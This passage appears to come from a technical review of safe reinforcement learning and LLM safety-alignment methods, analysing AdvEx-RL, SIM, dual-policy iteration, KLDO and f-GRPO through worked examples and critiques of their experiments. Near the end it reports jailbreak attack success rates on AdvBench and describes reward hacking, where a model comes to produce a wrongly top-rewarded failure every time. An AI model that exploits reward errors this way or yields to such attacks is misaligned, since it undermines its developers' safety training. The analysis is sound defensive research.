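where Q now includes future entropy bonuses and V(s) = α · ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the definition of the KL gives, for any other policy π,

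KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_adv(·|s) ) = E_π[ V(s) − Q(s, a) ] / α − H(π(·|s))

where H is the entropy of π, the average of −ln π(a|s). The more harmful an action is, the higher its Q and the less it adds to the KL.

Suppose each crash carries a penalty of 1, swerving carries none, and α is 0.2. The ideal adversary chooses each of the two crashes 49.8% of the time and swerves 0.3% of the time. Always swerving gives a divergence of 5.7 nats from this adversary, while always choosing crash B gives only 0.7. The formula guarantees that any policy with a divergence of at least 5.5 nats from this adversary crashes at most 3.9% of the time.

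This requires the adversary to have learned about every kind of harm. Training normally rewards it for finding one reliable way to crash, and the entropy bonus helps only with alternatives that the adversary has tried and that its network can represent.

Continuous actions cause a further difficulty because a policy's entropy H over them can be negative and has no lower limit. Halving the standard deviation of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy adds 0.69 nats to −H, whether the policy is centred on a safe action or one that causes a crash.

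An agent can also build up a high total KL over many steps by staying where harm is possible. Suppose an agent stands at the edge of a cliff for up to 1,000 steps. At each step it can jump, stay, or walk inland, which ends the episode safely. Staying carries a 0.1% risk of slipping, and a fall counts as 1 unit of harm and ends the episode. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the ideal adversary stays 88.4% of the time, because each further choice adds to its entropy bonus. It jumps 11.6% of the time and walks inland about five times in a million.

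An agent that walks inland at once scores 12.2 nats and never falls. An agent that always stays scores 0.12 nats per step, which adds up to an average of 78 nats per episode, and it falls in 63% of episodes.

The cause is a mismatch in discounting. The adversary discounts future costs, while the objective that Rahman and colleagues print adds up the KL without a discount. If the designer discounts the KL at the same rate, then the V terms of successive steps cancel, leaving

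discounted KL = ( V(start) − expected discounted cost ) / α − discounted entropy

Walking inland now scores 12.2 nats and staying scores 11.2, so the safer policy wins.

In this form, a version of the theorem is true for discrete actions, but the adversary is unnecessary. Maximising the discounted KL is the same as minimising the policy's own expected cost plus α times its entropy. A designer with a simulator that outputs costs could train a policy on this objective directly. An adversary might still help in practice by finding violations that the safety policy would rarely encounter.

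### The objective used in training

Rahman and colleagues do not train the safety policy on the KL alone. They add a critic term so that it also brings the agent back to a safe state. The printed objective averages

ln π_safe(a|s) − Q_est(s, a) + ln π_adv(a|s)

Q_est is a second critic. It learns to predict the immediate cost plus the discounted value that the adversary's critic gives to the safety policy's next action. Subtracting Q_est favours actions that lead to states where the adversary could do less harm.

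The last term has a plus sign where it should have a minus. The KL is the average of ln π_safe − ln π_adv, as Rahman and colleagues' derivation shows a few lines earlier. With the plus sign, the objective rewards actions that the adversary favours. For the ideal adversary with α = 0.2, always choosing crash B would score −1.7 and always swerving would score −5.7, so the safety policy would learn to crash. The good experimental results suggest that the plus sign is a misprint.

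With the correct sign, the critic term helps but may be too small. In the example where the adversary had hardly ever tried crash B, always choosing that crash scores 500 − 1 = 499, while swerving scores 3.9. The critic's penalty for a crash would have to be more than 496, rather than 1, for swerving to score higher.

### What the experiments measured

Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL in the Safety Gym benchmark and in three simulated navigation tasks, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They compared it with seven other methods, including plain SAC, which they also used to train AdvEx-RL's adversary and task policy. During testing, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random or deliberately harmful ones. In one task, they also made the environment's dynamics ten times as variable as in training.

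Without disturbances, the baselines had the maximum safety score. Most of their scores fell sharply as the disturbances grew, while AdvEx-RL's stayed above 75%. Each result is an average over 100 episodes.

An episode without a violation scores 100%, and an episode with one scores the percentage of its maximum length that passed before the violation. The average score is therefore not the share of episodes without a violation. An average of 75% could mean that a quarter of the episodes ended in a violation at the start, or that every episode ended in one three quarters of the way through.

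The comparison also can't show how much of the safety came from the KL term, because AdvEx-RL differs from most of the baselines in several ways, including its shield, its separate safety policy and a critic trained on deliberate violations. Even plain SAC, with no safety measures, was reasonably safe in some tests. Recovery RL, which also switches to a separate safety policy but learns from demonstrations of violations, came second under strong disturbances. In the experiments with a safe guide, too, transferring control improved safety more than the KL term did.

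An ablation study, which removes one component at a time, can separate such effects. Rahman and colleagues divide AdvEx-RL into the task policy, the safety policy and the shield for their ablation, and report the results in an appendix. Removing the safety policy removes both the KL term and the critic term, so it can't show which of them mattered. A direct test would keep the shield and replace the safety policy with one that picks the action with the lowest Q.

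### Learning from good and bad trajectories

A designer can also use a policy's own failures as the behaviour to avoid. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, call a trajectory good if it earns a high reward and stays within a cost limit, and bad if it earns a low reward or exceeds the limit. Their method, SIM, mixes the current policy's occupancy measure equally with that of the good trajectories, then maximises

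KL( mixture ‖ bad trajectories )

An early version of the objective minimised the KL divergence from the good behaviour while maximising the KL divergence from the bad, but it needed two discriminators and was unstable.

SIM also has a sign error. The ratio inside the logarithm is upside down in both the printed formula and the algorithm's reward. An agent trained on the reward as printed would learn to imitate its bad trajectories. In the experiments, the agent learned to avoid costs, so this is probably another misprint.

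Mixing in good behaviour does not by itself solve the problem of the two crashes. Suppose the good trajectories always swerve and the bad ones follow the adversary's distribution. A policy that always swerves scores 3.9 nats, while one that always chooses crash B scores 251 nats.

SIM's main advantage is that it keeps adding the agent's new failures to the bad set. Once crash B makes up 10% of that set, with crash A's share falling to match, always choosing crash B scores 2.4 nats, while swerving still scores 3.9. AdvEx-RL trains its adversary before the safety policy, so nothing corrects the adversary when the safety policy finds a new way to crash.

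Hoang and colleagues tested SIM in six Safety Gym environments with a cost limit of 18. They started from a policy trained with a looser limit of 28, which produced more high-reward and more unsafe trajectories to learn from. SIM earned the highest rewards of the methods that stayed within the limit, ahead of CPO and three newer algorithms. In two of the environments, they also found that using only bad trajectories worked worse than using both good and bad ones.

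In their theory, a policy that never produces a bad trajectory and keeps the relative odds of all the others has an average reward at least as high as before and an average cost within the limit. A policy that only has to avoid bad trajectories can choose any of the others, including ones with little reward. The proof applies to a simpler version that raises or lowers the probability of whole trajectories, not to the KL objective.

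### Keeping a violating policy close

Another method uses a policy that seeks violations but is kept close to the safe policy. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the "safety paradox". An agent learns to predict danger from its own violations, so as it becomes safer and commits fewer of them, its predictions become less accurate, and it may then become less safe again.

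The prediction is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the relative error in estimating this average, and show that under certain conditions the bound is higher for the safer of two policies. One condition is that both policies move closer to a violation at least half of the time, so the proof doesn't cover states where a policy usually moves away from one. The experiments are important because a higher upper bound also doesn't prove a larger error.

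The remedy is a second policy, the *dual policy*, which is trained to violate the constraints. Once more than 95% of the states in the data look safe, the dual policy collects half of the new samples, while the total number of samples stays the same. The main policy learns from both sets of data. The method limits the KL between the two policies in both directions, and the main policy's objective does not reward distance from the dual policy.

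The limit keeps the dual policy's samples statistically useful. To correct for that policy's behaviour, the program weights each sample by a product of probability ratios, one for each step taken so far. If KL(dual‖main) is 1 nat per step, the average logarithm of this weight after 20 steps is −20, so a typical weight is about two in a billion and the sample contributes almost nothing. At 0.05 nats per step, a typical weight after 20 steps is 0.37. Maximising the KL, as AdvEx-RL does, would make the violating policy's data useless under this weighting.

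In 14 simulated tasks, the method had the lowest average cost of all those tested and almost the highest return. Yang and colleagues also ran it without the dual policy, the kind of comparison AdvEx-RL needs. In that version, violations made up less than 1% of the data in nearly every task, and costs still spiked at the end of training. Adding the dual policy raised the share of violations about tenfold in most tasks and made the predictions of danger more accurate in the four tasks where they measured the error. These results support using an unsafe policy to collect data, but they depend on a simulator, where the extra violations do no harm.

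### Preferred and rejected answers

Language-model training can also push a model away from bad behaviour. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several methods for learning from human preferences estimate a divergence between the distributions of preferred answers, p₊, and rejected answers, p₋. KTO estimates TV, and BCO estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. DPO's loss is only bounded in terms of TV and doesn't match any known divergence.

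They also introduce KLDO, which estimates KL(preferred‖rejected). It minimises

−E₊[ r(x) ] + ln E₋[ exp(r(x)) ], with r(x) = β · ln( π(x)/π₀(x) )

where E₊ and E₋ average over the preferred and rejected answers. The lowest possible value is exactly −KL(preferred‖rejected).

Unlike AdvEx-RL, this training does not increase the divergence it estimates. The data fix both distributions, and the model learns the ratio between them. The optimal policy is

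π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · ( p₊(x)/p₋(x) )^(1/β)

This is the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty when the reward is ln(p₊/p₋), so it has the same weakness with rare failures. Suppose a good answer has probability 0.5 under the reference model and is 100 times as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones. Suppose also that a harmful answer has a reference probability of one in a million, but labelling errors have made it 1,000 times as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 20,000 times as often as the good one.

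Haldar and colleagues trained five small models and measured how often adversarial prompts from a benchmark called AdvBench succeeded in producing an undesired answer.

| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.15% | 13.27% | 4.66% | 10.77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.15% | 3.27% | 0.00% | 8.08% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.00% | 4.23% | 1.73% | 2.88% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.69% | 40.38% | 3.08% | 1.92% |
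| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.62% | 0.96% | 0.58% | 0.19% |

KLDO had the lowest rate for two models, and BCO had the lowest for the other three. In theory the two methods have the same optimal policy, so the differences between them must come from training and limited data.

The choice of data also mattered. Preference data usually pairs a harmless question with two helpful answers, one better than the other. Haldar and colleagues instead used a refusal as the rejected answer to every harmless question, which makes the contrast between complying and refusing clearer. For Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 30% to 59%, depending on the method.

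Models whose internal representations of safe and harmful prompts were further apart tended to resist attacks better, but the correlation was only −0.44, so this separation explains about a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of the attack success rate.

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training on numerical rewards. In each round, the f-GRPO method treats answers with above-average rewards as aligned and those with below-average rewards as unaligned. The two groups never overlap, so the divergence between them is always at its maximum, which for KL is infinite. The divergence therefore does not measure how safe the model has become.

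In an idealised version with unlimited samples, the method guarantees that the average reward rises every round until the model gives only answers with the highest possible reward, whatever the value of β. If a one-in-a-million failure mistakenly has the highest reward, the model ends up producing it every time. For learned rewards, Haldar and colleagues propose a hybrid that also trains on human preferences, and report that it reduced reward hacking in their safety experiments.
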